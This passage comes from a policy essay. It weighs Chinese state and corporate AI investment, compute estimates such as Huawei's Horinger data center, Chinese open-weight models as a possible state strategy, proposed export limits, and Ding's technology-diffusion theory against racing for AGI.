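Beijing knows that these funds often work badly. In January 2025 the General Office of the State Council (2025) issued rules meant to stop local governments from using the funds to poach companies from their neighbors, and to stop officials from micromanaging investments. The rules also address fund managers who are incompetent or too afraid of losses.

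### Four national programs

Four large national programs often feature in accounts of Chinese state support for AI.

| Program | Announced size | Timing | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third chip "Big Fund" | 344 billion yuan | 15 years from May 2024 | Stakes in the chip industry |
| National AI industry fund | 60 billion yuan | From January 2025 | Stakes in AI companies, mainly early-stage ones |
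| Bank of China pledge | At least 1 trillion yuan | Five years from January 2025 | Loans, bonds and equity for companies across the AI industry |
| National venture guidance fund | About 1 trillion yuan | 20 years; announced March 2025 | Start-ups in AI, quantum technology and other fields |

The finance ministry is the largest investor in the Big Fund, whose other backers include state-owned banks and investment firms linked to local governments. The fund's earlier two rounds had mixed results, including corruption scandals, and the third is almost as large as the first two combined, according to Fortune (2024).

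The AI fund has the clearest connection to model developers. Ma and Tan (2025) report in *China sets up 60b yuan national AI fund to accelerate tech innovation* that the industry and finance ministries founded it and that its purposes include AI infrastructure. The Star (2025) reports in *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* that it focuses on early-stage companies. If the fund invested its full 60 billion yuan over ten years, it would spend an average of 6 billion yuan a year, less than Zhipu and MiniMax together would spend on research in 2026 if they continued at the rate of their first six months.

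The four programs' combined total of about 2.4 trillion yuan is misleading. The Standard's *China unveils AI driven investment firm* gives the AI fund's registered capital as 60.06 billion yuan. The Big Fund supplied 60 billion of that, according to zhangxinyue (2025), so counting both funds in full counts that money twice. The central government put 100 billion yuan into the venture fund and hopes that local governments and private investors will supply most of the other 900 billion. Bank of China's borrowers will have to repay their loans. State equity in the four programs is roughly 444 billion yuan, less than a fifth of the total, plus whatever part of Bank of China's pledge takes the form of shares.

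This calculation leaves out hundreds of provincial and city funds, so it understates total investment by the Chinese state. Loans also matter, because a state bank may lend to a company that private banks would refuse.

### State stakes in model developers

State investors own parts of several model developers. China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, holds about 10 percent of iFlytek. A Shanghai state investment company has backed the start-up StepFun, and funds from Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen joined a 5-billion-yuan investment in another start-up, Baichuan, in 2024. In March 2025, investors owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put about 1.8 billion yuan into a third start-up, Zhipu, which lost more than that in the first half of the year.

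Small government stakes can still be influential. In *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), the Congressional Research Service cites a study of Chinese AI companies that took venture capital from both the government and private investors. In 71 percent of cases the government invested first, which may have encouraged private investors to follow. A city fund can therefore help a company raise far more than the fund contributes. The government's investments also often give it a say in company decisions.

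China's largest AI developers depend much less on state money. Alibaba and Tencent can pay for data centers with profits, borrowing or share sales. The government's 1 percent stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary gives the state influence but provides the company with little money.

### The 2 trillion yuan data center plan

On June 9, 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* reported that China was preparing to spend about 2 trillion yuan on data centers over five years. Anonymous sources said the NDRC and other agencies were drafting the plan, and that state telecoms companies would run most of the sites. Chinese chips would make up at least 80 percent of the total.

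A day later, Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) replied that the figure dated from January 2025. When three agencies issued guidelines on data infrastructure that month, officials projected that the construction would "drive total investment of around RMB 2 trillion over five years." The amount and period match, so Bloomberg's sources were probably describing the same program, although the requirement for Chinese chips may have been new.

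Bloomberg described money that China was preparing to spend, but the officials in 2025 forecast total investment, which could include money from private companies. If Trivium is right, the $295 billion is not a state budget, and nobody outside the government knows how much of it the state would pay.

Trivium also compared the plan with American spending and called the Chinese figure "peanuts." Two trillion yuan over five years comes to about $59 billion a year, or 8 percent of the $760 billion that Trivium expected American hyperscalers (companies that run the largest cloud data centers) to spend in 2026.

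That conclusion is too strong, because it compares a Chinese government program with the capital spending of American companies. China also has hyperscalers, and their capital spending should be included in the Chinese total.

### Comparing companies with companies

*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier. It was the first quarter in which all three spent more cash than they brought in.

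Spending stayed high in the third quarter. *腾讯再投814亿元加码AI，投入产出拐点何时出现？* (李, 2026) reports that Tencent's capex was 81.4 billion yuan, more than six times the figure a year earlier. Tencent's spending in those three months exceeded the entire national AI fund. *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) reports that Alibaba spent 50.5 billion yuan, after 67.8 billion the quarter before. Together, the two companies spent nearly $20 billion, not counting Baidu.

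ByteDance is probably the largest spender, but it doesn't publish full accounts. In May it raised its 2026 budget by at least 25 percent (Feng 2026, *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*). By September it was considering spending as much as $70 billion (Dina 2026, *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year*). That would be more than double its 2025 spending, which must therefore have been less than about $35 billion.

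These figures give a rough range for 2026. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu would spend $80 billion in a full year at $20 billion a quarter. The low estimate is $60 billion, which counts only three quarters at that rate because spending was lower early in the year. ByteDance would add $35 billion to $70 billion. 鞭牛士's *字节跳动获近300亿美元贷款，为今年亚洲第二大美元贷款* (2026) puts spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at up to $725 billion, slightly less than Trivium's figure.

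| Comparison for 2026 | China | United States | China as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivium's: the data center plan against company capex | $59 billion | $760 billion | 8% |
| Companies only, low estimate | $95 billion | $760 billion | 13% |
| Companies only, high estimate | $150 billion | $725 billion | 21% |
| Companies plus the whole data center plan | $209 billion | $725 billion | 29% |

The last row favors China because it counts all of the plan's money as additional to the companies' own spending, and because it includes Chinese state telecoms companies but leaves out American builders such as Oracle and SpaceX. A reasonable range for Chinese spending is therefore between an eighth and a little over a quarter of American spending, well above Trivium's 8 percent but far from parity.

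Chinese spending is growing quickly, but the dollar gap between Chinese and American spending has widened. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the major American companies spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. If they reach $725 billion in 2026, the increase of about $305 billion will be at least twice the four Chinese companies' total spending.

An advocate of racing could reply that China only needs to spend enough to build AGI, not to match American spending. This is a good point, because the Chinese sums are very large by historical standards. Spending of $95 billion to $150 billion is about 0.5 to 0.75 percent of China's GDP of roughly $20 trillion. Berg and Ho put the Manhattan Project at 0.4 percent of American GDP in its peak year. Chinese companies are already spending on the scale of a megaproject, although they divide the money among themselves and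 use much of it to serve customers. Comparing Chinese and American spending shows which country is more likely to build AGI first, but since nobody knows how much AGI would cost, it doesn't show whether China could build it.

### Where the money comes from

Dina reports that two American banks, Citigroup and JPMorgan, are coordinating the $29.6 billion loan to ByteDance. Lenders offered more than $30 billion, so ByteDance borrowed more than it had planned, at a lower interest rate than on its last foreign loan. Alibaba raised HK$80 billion in August by selling new shares. These are ordinary ways for a profitable company to raise money, and they don't suggest that the state is paying for most of the construction.

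They also give investors some influence over how long the spending lasts. 饶 reports that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, expects each investment in AI computing to pay for itself within three years. He also expects that from late 2028 the company will bring in more cash than it spends. In November Wu said that Alibaba might lower its long-term target for computing capacity because governments were changing their rules on access to computing power. A company in a state program to reach AGI first would probably not tell shareholders that it might build less.

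### What the money buys

Spending is only a rough guide to computing power, and the possible corrections pull in different directions.

Construction is cheaper and faster in China. Everlyn and colleagues find that developers there routinely finish a 100-megawatt data center in under a year. But chips and servers usually make up most of an AI data center's cost. Suppose the building and its electrical equipment account for a third of the cost, and China can build them for half the American price. The whole site would then cost about 17 percent less, and a Chinese share of 21 percent would rise to about 25 percent. Cheap electricity doesn't affect this calculation because it lowers operating costs, which aren't part of capex.

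Hidden subsidies also make the Chinese effort larger than it looks. Local governments may offer cheap land or pay part of a company's computing bill. The state-owned grid companies plan to invest 5 trillion yuan ($746 billion) between 2026 and 2030, which is 40 percent more than in the previous five years and two and a half times the size of the data center plan. Only a small part of this belongs in a comparison of AI spending, because most of it will serve homes and factories, and American utilities also invest in their grids. Still, Chinese developers are much less likely than American ones to have to wait for power.

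ByteDance rents nearly all of its data center space, so its capital spending leaves out construction that landlords fund and ByteDance repays through rent. The omission is large because ByteDance occupies about a fifth of China's data center capacity, although American companies also rent many of their sites.

Other corrections reduce the Chinese share. Tencent's capex includes land, offices and intellectual property, according to 东方财富网's *腾讯：第三季度资本开支达814.33亿元* (2026), just as Amazon's includes warehouses. Some of Tencent's recent payments were deposits on later deliveries. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026) reports that the company considers its payments in the second and third quarters abnormally high. Alibaba attributes part of its spending increase to higher prices for chip components, which raise its costs without adding computing power.

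Adding these figures together risks double counting. If Bank of China lends Alibaba money to buy servers, that money appears in both the bank's pledge and Alibaba's capital spending, and perhaps also in the data center plan.

The largest correction is for chip quality. Huawei's Ascend 910C has about three-quarters of the computing power of an Nvidia H100, while Nvidia's newer B200 has two and a half times that of an H100. Chinese companies that can't buy the best American chips therefore get less computing power from each server. Renting chips abroad partly makes up for this. Everlyn and colleagues estimate that Chinese companies rent hundreds of thousands of AI chips from Western cloud providers.

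### Huawei's data center at Horinger

Analysts can avoid many of these accounting problems by estimating computing power directly. Cottier and Bye did this for Epoch AI in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (November 2026), using a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia.

Cottier and Bye started by counting and measuring the cooling units at each building in satellite images. From this they estimated how much heat the building could get rid of, and so how much power its servers could use. They excluded one group of buildings that had too little cooling for modern AI chips. Four others could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Spinning fans and what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower suggested that three of them were running.

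They then used Huawei's estimated sales to work out which chips it probably had available when each building opened. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. Colossus 2, the SpaceX data center in Tennessee that is the world's largest, has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger.

The estimate is uncertain because nobody outside Huawei can count the chips. Cottier and Bye are 90 percent confident that Horinger has between 36,000 and 141,000 H100-equivalents. If their estimate for Colossus 2 is right, that range is 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2's capacity.

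Horinger is growing quickly, but not fast enough to close the gap. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), its computing power grew from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026, at an estimated total cost of $6.4 billion. Epoch AI expects it to reach 141,000 by early 2028. At Horinger's cost per unit of computing power, matching Colossus 2 would take about $90 billion, more than ByteDance is considering spending in a year.

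Horinger alone can't represent the whole country. Cottier and Bye searched widely and found only two Chinese data centers likely to match or slightly exceed it, but they could have missed others. In July, *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) described a report that Zhipu had built a far larger site using only Chinese chips. Zhipu had switched on only part of it, and a site's power capacity doesn't show how much computing its chips can do.

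China's chips are also widely dispersed. Horinger had only about 11 percent of the 910C chips that Huawei had sold. Huawei had sold 907,000 of them by the end of March 2026, equivalent to about 690,000 H100s, or roughly 60 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2. Even if Beijing had seized them all for a single project, it would have had less computing power than one American company has at one site, unless it added the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies own.

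China is short of chips rather than buildings. Everlyn and colleagues count more than 24 gigawatts of data center capacity in China, 43 percent of the 56 gigawatts in the United States, but warn that published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15. The gap in chip production is much larger. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia.

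One cause is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei can use in 2026, and will have 11 times as much in 2028. But over the same period, Nvidia will get more computing power out of each gigabyte. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. This is the strongest evidence against the resources premise, because Beijing can't fix the shortage quickly by spending more money.

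### How far Chinese models trail

The best Chinese models are only months behind the best US ones, even though China has much less computing power. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities put the average lag between 2023 and early 2026 at seven months, with a range of four to 14.

Chan saw a clear American lead in mathematics and coding, but in video generation Everlyn and colleagues rate Seedance, from the Chinese company ByteDance, as the state of the art.

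Hacking is the area that most worries Washington. The House Committee on Homeland Security and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that it is no longer safe to assume that Chinese models are six months behind in cybersecurity. They cite an American developer's report from September that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The National Institute of Standards and Technology called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for such work. But Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview about five months earlier, which implies a lag close to the six months that the committees say is no longer safe to assume. Their concern is still reasonable because anyone can download Zhipu's model, while Anthropic restricted access to its own.

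Several factors may explain how Chinese companies build strong models with limited resources. Brookings credits them with advances in efficiency, citing DeepSeek's V3.2, which nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 on complex reasoning. Some also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic has accused three Chinese labs of doing this on a large scale. Brookings thinks distillation explains only part of their success, because it has limits and the labs have published their own innovations.

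The explanation matters for the resources premise. If efficiency is the main reason, China might reach AGI with a fraction of American spending, so the dollar comparison would be a poor guide. If distillation and imitation are the main reasons, Chinese companies need someone ahead of them to copy, and their present spending could keep them close behind but never put them ahead.

Advocates of racing expect AI systems to take over AI research, and this is the future that worries them most. Computing power would also matter more then, because a country's chips would limit how many of those systems it could run and how many experiments they could do. China's shortage of chips would handicap it much more than it does now, when a few hundred talented researchers can partly make up for it.

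## Open-weight models as a Chinese state strategy

China's shortage of chips helps explain why so many of its AI companies give their models away, but some American officials see this as a state strategy. They describe China as mobilized to get its models into the world's software and factories. This picture is very different from the secret AGI project Altman described to intelligence officials, and it has led to different demands.

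### The two loops

Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a staff paper for the USCC, argues that open models and industrial data reinforce each other through two cycles.

The first cycle takes place in software. A Chinese lab publishes a model's weights and charges customers little to use it on the lab's servers. Developers download the model, adapt it and often publish their own versions. Other labs build on these versions, so they can skip the most expensive stage of training. The improved models attract more users, and the cycle starts again. For example, ByteDance adapted one of Alibaba's Qwen models to write captions for videos, and in late 2025 the adapted model was the most downloaded on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models.

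The second cycle takes place in factories, warehouses and robots. Open models make it cheap for a manufacturer to start using AI, and using it generates data that isn't available on the internet. Developers use the data to improve the model, and the manufacturer can then give it harder jobs. In Luong's example, a factory in Guangdong used data from its cameras to improve automated quality inspection. Its equipment repair rate fell by 20 percent, which saved more than 1 million yuan a year.

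Small models connect the two cycles. A model that inspects parts on a production line doesn't need broad abilities, so it can run on modest hardware. Luong cites Nvidia researchers who found that small models cost 10 to 30 times less than frontier models for routine tasks. American export controls target the chips used to train the largest models, so Luong thinks they do little to slow the second cycle.

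The argument is weakest in explaining how factory data reaches the model's developer. A manufacturer that runs Qwen on its own computers sends nothing back to Alibaba unless it decides to share or sell its data. Luong acknowledges that Chinese law restricts the sharing of personal data, and that a co-founder of Zhipu has called the country's best data "fragmented and scattered." The government has responded with a national platform for registering public data and with accounting rules that let companies count data as an asset. Although the Guangdong factory shows that AI can save money at one site, it doesn't show that factory data has improved the next Qwen model.

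Foreigners can take part in the first cycle too. American companies can download and improve Chinese models, and DeepSeek transferred R1's reasoning ability to versions of Meta's Llama as well as Qwen. China gains an advantage only if its labs learn more from this shared work than their rivals do.

Luong's picture of China differs from the one the USCC presented in 2024. Luong takes the Chinese term for general AI to mean broadly capable systems that serve goals such as higher factory output. Luong also leaves open whether China chose openness or was forced into it. But Luong says many Chinese researchers expect AI that acts in the physical world to lead to AGI, and suggests that Congress has paid this route too little attention.

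### The House committees' case

In November 2026, after a seven-month investigation, the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that China distributes open-weight models in order to make other countries depend on them. The committees reviewed documents from three American companies that use the models: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

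The committees' evidence of intent is mainly two quotations. In one, the State Council called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence." In the other, researchers at a state academy described an approach combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding."

The first quotation shows an official ambition, but a government can want its country's software to be influential without planning to trap anyone. The second is much closer to what the committees allege, but researchers wrote it, and they may have been describing what companies already did or recommending what the state should do. It is therefore weak evidence of a decision by Chinese leaders.

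The committees also argue that Chinese models will be harder to remove than Huawei's telecoms equipment was, because a company can download a model once, rename it and build it into other products, and a customer may never learn where it came from. This is a good point about tracing the models, but users would depend less on Chinese developers than phone networks did on Huawei. A phone network needs spare parts and updates from its supplier, while downloaded weights keep working even if the developer goes bankrupt or Beijing cuts off access. Users depend on China mainly for the next version. The committees say replacing a model can take months of work, so Chinese developers would still have some leverage over their customers.

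### Ordered, endorsed, paid for or useful

Someone who calls open release a state strategy may mean that Beijing ordered it, endorsed it after it succeeded, pays for it, or merely benefits from it.

There is little evidence that the Chinese state ordered companies to release open-weight models, and nobody has produced an instruction telling any of them to do so. The State Council encouraged open-source platforms in its 2017 plan, and the phrase Xi used in July 2026, "open source and openness," goes back to that document. But Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the plan's drafters could not have foreseen large language models and were thinking of technology sharing in general. The companies have also made different choices. Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu all keep some models closed, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas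 access to China's top AI models* (2026).

The evidence that the Chinese state endorsed open models is much stronger. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. That summer Premier Li Qiang told a World Economic Forum meeting that Chinese innovation was "open and open-source," and in August the State Council made open-source ecosystems a priority of its AI Plus initiative. Luong says the government began promoting open AI models after DeepSeek's success.

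Official support for open-source software in general predates support for open-weight models. In the early 2000s a state academy ran a government-funded project to replace Microsoft Windows with a version of Linux, and in 2020 technology companies and state-affiliated bodies set up a foundation for open-source projects. Chinese founders would therefore have known that open release was likely to please officials, even if nobody had asked for it.

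Luong reports that governments in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have invested millions in developing open-source AI. Other subsidies can also benefit closed models. Three provincial-level governments have offered to cut cloud companies' power bills by as much as half, and Beijing subsidizes customers' access to models. State shareholders help some developers survive their losses, but there is no sign that they require those developers to publish weights.

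Luong also connects state support with the number of open Chinese models, which rose from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025. The American total rose from 213 to 622 over the same period. China's total grew much faster in percentage terms, but American developers added more models, 409 compared with 305. A country can evidently produce many open models without a state campaign.

The benefits to the Chinese state are the easiest to establish. DeepSeek showed that China was less far behind than most people had thought, and cheap open models make it harder for the American companies that Washington's chip controls were meant to help to keep charging high prices. Beijing would benefit in these ways even if it had not planned to.

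Webster argues that the Chinese government could certainly stop companies from publishing weights, so officials must have considered the release of models such as DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 an acceptable risk. This is compatible with all four claims.

### Why a company gives a model away

Open release makes commercial sense for a company that entered the market late, has few chips and lacks a trusted brand.

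A developer with few chips struggles to serve millions of users while training its next model. If it publishes the weights, other people can run the model on their own hardware. Publication also helps with customers who distrust Chinese servers. A German bank may refuse to send customer records to a server in Hangzhou, but it can run a Chinese model in its own data center. Popularity among programmers helps a start-up attract investors and staff. Alibaba has another reason to publish, because people who like Qwen may rent servers from its cloud business.

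*Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), Chan's April testimony to Congress, likewise presents open release as a way for companies with limited computing power and capital to win users. Chan adds that American companies earn far more money directly from their models because they keep most of the best ones closed, so they have less reason to give models away.

The order in which companies opened their models fits this explanation. Alibaba published its first Qwen weights in August 2023, a month after Meta released Llama 2 for commercial use. Meta was also trying to catch up with OpenAI. Baidu kept its models closed, and its chief executive, Robin Li, argued in 2024 that closed models would stay ahead. In February 2025, within weeks of R1's release, Baidu announced that it would open its next Ernie models, and Li told investors that DeepSeek had shown how much openness helps adoption.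 Moonshot AI, whose early Kimi models were closed, published the weights of Kimi K2 in July 2025.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave a less commercial reason for releasing models openly in a 2024 interview. He said keeping a model closed gives a company only a temporary lead, publishing research helps attract talented people, and open source is more about culture than business. Founders have an interest in sounding generous and would be unlikely to mention pressure from officials, but Liang said this months before he met China's premier and president, when DeepSeek was still little known.

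American companies reached a similar conclusion without state involvement. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models, and in August 2025 the company released two, its first since GPT-2.

The commercial explanation is less complete for companies with heavy losses. Publishing a model lets competitors copy its methods and lets other cloud companies sell access to it. A start-up can keep publishing models for years only if its investors are patient. State money may matter here because it can keep the start-up in business until it finds a way to charge for its work.

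### What the adoption figures measure

Chinese models are now very popular with programmers, but each measure of their popularity leaves something out.

| Measure | Finding | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads from Hugging Face | Chinese models passed American ones in August 2025 | Whether anyone used the model; use inside China, which restricts access to the site |
| Derivative models | More than 100,000 based on Qwen by the end of 2025 | Whether the changes were significant; private versions |
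| Visits to chatbot websites | American models received 93 percent in August 2025 | Models that companies run on their own servers |
| Tokens on Vercel's AI Gateway, which connects programmers to many models | Open models processed 54 percent on August 25, 2026 | Programmers who use other services; each country's share |

Chinese models took the lead in downloads in the same month that American models received 93 percent of website visits. The two measures cover different groups, since programmers download weights and most of the public uses a website. In December 2025 ChatGPT's site had 5.7 billion visits, almost 13 times DeepSeek's 451 million.

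Download counts are also a poor measure of use, because a student might download a model and never use it, while a company might download one copy and serve a million customers with it. Derivatives are easier to interpret because someone had to produce them, but Luong's monthly counts include compressed copies and merged models as well as substantial adaptations.

The Vercel figures in Global Times' *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026) also change quickly. Open models' share of tokens fell from a record 62 percent to 54 percent in three days. Several Chinese models drove the surge to 62 percent, but the share includes open models from every country.

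The evidence from individual companies is firmer. Chan notes that Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, has said the company's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen because it is fast, capable and cheap. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the three companies the House committees investigated used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

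These examples don't show how common the practice is. A partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has suggested that 80 percent of American start-ups build on Chinese models. Luong calls this a rough estimate, and it is much less reliable than the download counts. The House committees concede that much of this use is hard to track.

### Whether adoption brings soft power

The political scientist Joseph Nye coined the term soft power for a country's ability to get what it wants through attraction, without force or payment. Webster thinks people who build on Chinese technology might look more kindly on China. This is plausible for programmers, who know which models they use and often admire the people who made them.

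The claim that adoption wins sympathy for Beijing's policies is less plausible for everyone else. A traveler who gets a refund from Airbnb's chatbot does not know that Qwen helped write the reply, and Airbnb chose Qwen for its price and performance. Neither has become more sympathetic. In Washington, adoption has led to a congressional investigation and proposals to restrict Chinese models.

Releasing models openly can also damage a country's image. The House committees cite public reports that an attacker used a Chinese open-source tool and a DeepSeek model to breach several large South Korean banks in the fall of 2026. Anyone could have used the same software, but Koreans may still associate the attack with China.

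Chinese models could give Beijing influence that doesn't depend on people liking China. Luong worries that developers around the world could come to build on them by default, which would let Chinese companies shape technical standards and data formats. The models may also censor political subjects, which hardly matters in a customer service agent but could matter a great deal in a school's history tutor. Chan reports that teams from Japan to Africa are building on Chinese models, and these models could remain the default in countries where American ones are too expensive. Adoption figures show that people use the models, but there is little evidence so far that this has changed any government's behavior.

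### Tighter licenses and possible export limits

In 2026 some Chinese developers began releasing their weights under stricter terms. Moonshot's July 2025 license for Kimi K2 required only that the largest commercial users display the model's name. The House committees report that newer Chinese licenses require some large users to negotiate separate agreements, and conclude that the "monetization phase" of the strategy has begun.

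Commercial motives explain tighter licenses at least as well as a state strategy does. A company that gave away its product to win users eventually has to earn money from some of them. Meta's 2023 license for Llama 2 required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, and nobody attributed that to a US government plan. To show a state strategy, the committees would need evidence that Chinese officials had arranged the change, or at least its timing.

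Possible export limits are harder to explain by commercial motives. In July 2026, The Straits Times carried a Reuters report that the Commerce Ministry had met with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Two of the three anonymous sources said the talks covered open models as well as closed ones. The limits might apply only to future models. At a roundtable in May, legal experts had discussed a possible system in which developers of basic open-source tools would file a notice, more advanced technology would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China or remain unpublished.

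Xi endorsed open source at the Shanghai AI conference on July 17, but he also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster concludes that Beijing wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them. Webster doubts that officials fear dissidents will use open models, because the state already monitors the platforms dissidents would need to reach people. Webster thinks a serious cyberattack on Chinese interests is a more likely reason for a crackdown.

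On October 16, two ministries formally proposed banning the export of 14 technologies and restricting 26 others, and described the revision as routine, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The proposal covers 23 technologies related to AI, including large language models, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

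Six days later, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. The account assured AI companies that they could continue their commercial efforts "as usual" (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*).

Officials were still debating whether to limit open release almost two years after R1, which suggests that it is not a settled state strategy. The debate also seems to have had defensive causes. Reuters' sources said Chinese officials were deeply worried about Anthropic's Mythos, and Beijing had already acted to stop AI companies and their technology from moving abroad. Washington had similar concerns and in June ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its most advanced models, though it later lifted the order for one of them.

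An advocate of the committees' view could reply that a supplier would restrict access once its customers were dependent. This reply would be more convincing if Beijing had tried to extract something from foreign users. But if free release and restriction both count as proof of the same plan, it is hard to see what could count against it.

The final rules could provide a better test. According to the account, the draft would apply when companies transfer the technology itself or install it abroad, but not when foreigners use Chinese models through APIs, websites or apps. If Beijing blocked most weights but left online services alone, foreigners would have to use services that a Chinese company could shut off. That would make them much more dependent than open weights do, and it would strengthen the committees' case. Registration has already changed the state's role, because DeepSeek and MiniMax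 now publish their models with explicit official approval.

### The demand for American open models

Americans who portray China this way mostly want the United States to produce better open models, and they don't ask for a secret AGI program. A House subcommittee passed Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act on September 1, 2026, and sent it to the full committee (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026). Evans had introduced the bill only five days earlier (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10152*, 2026).

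The bill would direct the Commerce Department to find out what keeps people from using American open models and to help remove those barriers. The department would also assess the risks of models from foreign adversaries, including censorship, data security and help with building weapons. It would compare the cost and performance of these models with those of American models and publish the results. Only models from American developers would qualify for support.

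The House committees' 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative, a list of components showing which models a product contains, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. The committees also examined whether American companies have an affordable domestic choice, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

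Much of this program would make sense even if Beijing had no strategy. American companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap and work well, and a good American alternative would appeal for the same reasons. Even Chan, a skeptic about Beijing's AGI ambitions, suggests financial incentives for American labs to release open models. The case for the ban on Chinese models in sensitive systems depends more on how much control the Chinese state has over their developers.

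Global Times accuses the bill's supporters of a double standard for promoting American open models while publicizing the dangers of foreign ones. The newspaper is owned by the Communist Party and so has reason to object. Two dozen companies and groups, including Microsoft, Meta and IBM, raised a different concern in July 2026, when they signed a letter from Nvidia's chief executive warning against "premature restrictions on open models." *China blows past America on AI*, a Washington Examiner opinion article about the release of Kimi K3, describes proposals in Washington to ban or severely limit open models. A broad ban would also restrict the American models that Evans wants to promote.

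American open models would also help Chinese labs, which is a problem for anyone who wants the United States both to release open models and to race for AGI. Luong reports that Meta moved toward closed models partly because companies such as DeepSeek had used Llama to improve their own. A race to dominance requires the United States to keep its best model from China, which is impossible if the model's weights are public. The government could encourage companies to publish older models and keep the newest ones secret. However, Webster observes that American companies keep even their trailing models closed while China apparently shares its best, and a programmer who can download the newest Kimi for free has little reason to use last year's American model.

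## Technology diffusion theory against the race to the frontier

Publishing a model's weights is one way to spread AI. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that spreading a technology does more for a country's power than inventing it. If his argument holds for AI, being first to AGI matters much less than the stakes premise assumes.

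Ding argues against the leading-sector account of how countries rise. *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, the Foundation for American Innovation's review of his book, quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's summary of that account, in which great powers gained hegemony through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors." In this account, the country that invents first earns large profits in a few fast-growing industries, and it has to earn them before others learn to copy. American officials who want to reach AGI first and keep it from China reason in much the same way.

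### How a technology's spread shifts power

Ding's theory is about general-purpose technologies, which take decades to raise productivity much because people have to reorganize their work around them. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in Manhattan in 1882, but the economic historian Paul David found that American factories did not gain much productivity from electricity until the 1920s. At first, factory owners replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the old system of shafts and belts. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work.

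A country needs many competent engineers to adopt a new technology across thousands of workplaces, and a few brilliant inventors can't replace them. Ding calls the schools and training systems that produce such engineers "skill infrastructure" and considers it the main reason some countries adopt a technology faster than others. An invention usually crosses borders within a few years, but a generation of trained workers is harder to import.

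Ding (2023) presented this argument to the USCC in February 2023, 21 months before the commission proposed its AGI program. That September, Ding (2023) told the Senate Intelligence Committee that his testimony mainly concerned economic growth and applied less to other ways AI could affect national security. The theory therefore challenges the claim that the first country to reach AGI would dominate economically, but it is much less useful for judging whether AGI would produce a decisive weapon.

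### Three industrial revolutions

Ding tests the theory on three periods when new technology could have changed which country led the world economy.

| Period | Leading-sector account | Ding's account | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1780 to 1840 | Britain led in cotton, iron and steam | Machinery spread through many British trades | Britain became the leading economy |
| About 1870 to 1914 | Dominance of chemicals and electrical equipment mattered most | Machine tools and interchangeable parts spread through American industry | The United States overtook Britain |
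| About 1960 to 2000 | Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips | Computers spread further through the American economy | Japan did not overtake the United States |

Ding attributes much of Britain's success to a large class of practical engineers. Trade associations connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs, and mechanics' institutes held evening lectures. France had outstanding scientists and elite engineering schools but trained fewer people to put machines to use in ordinary workshops.

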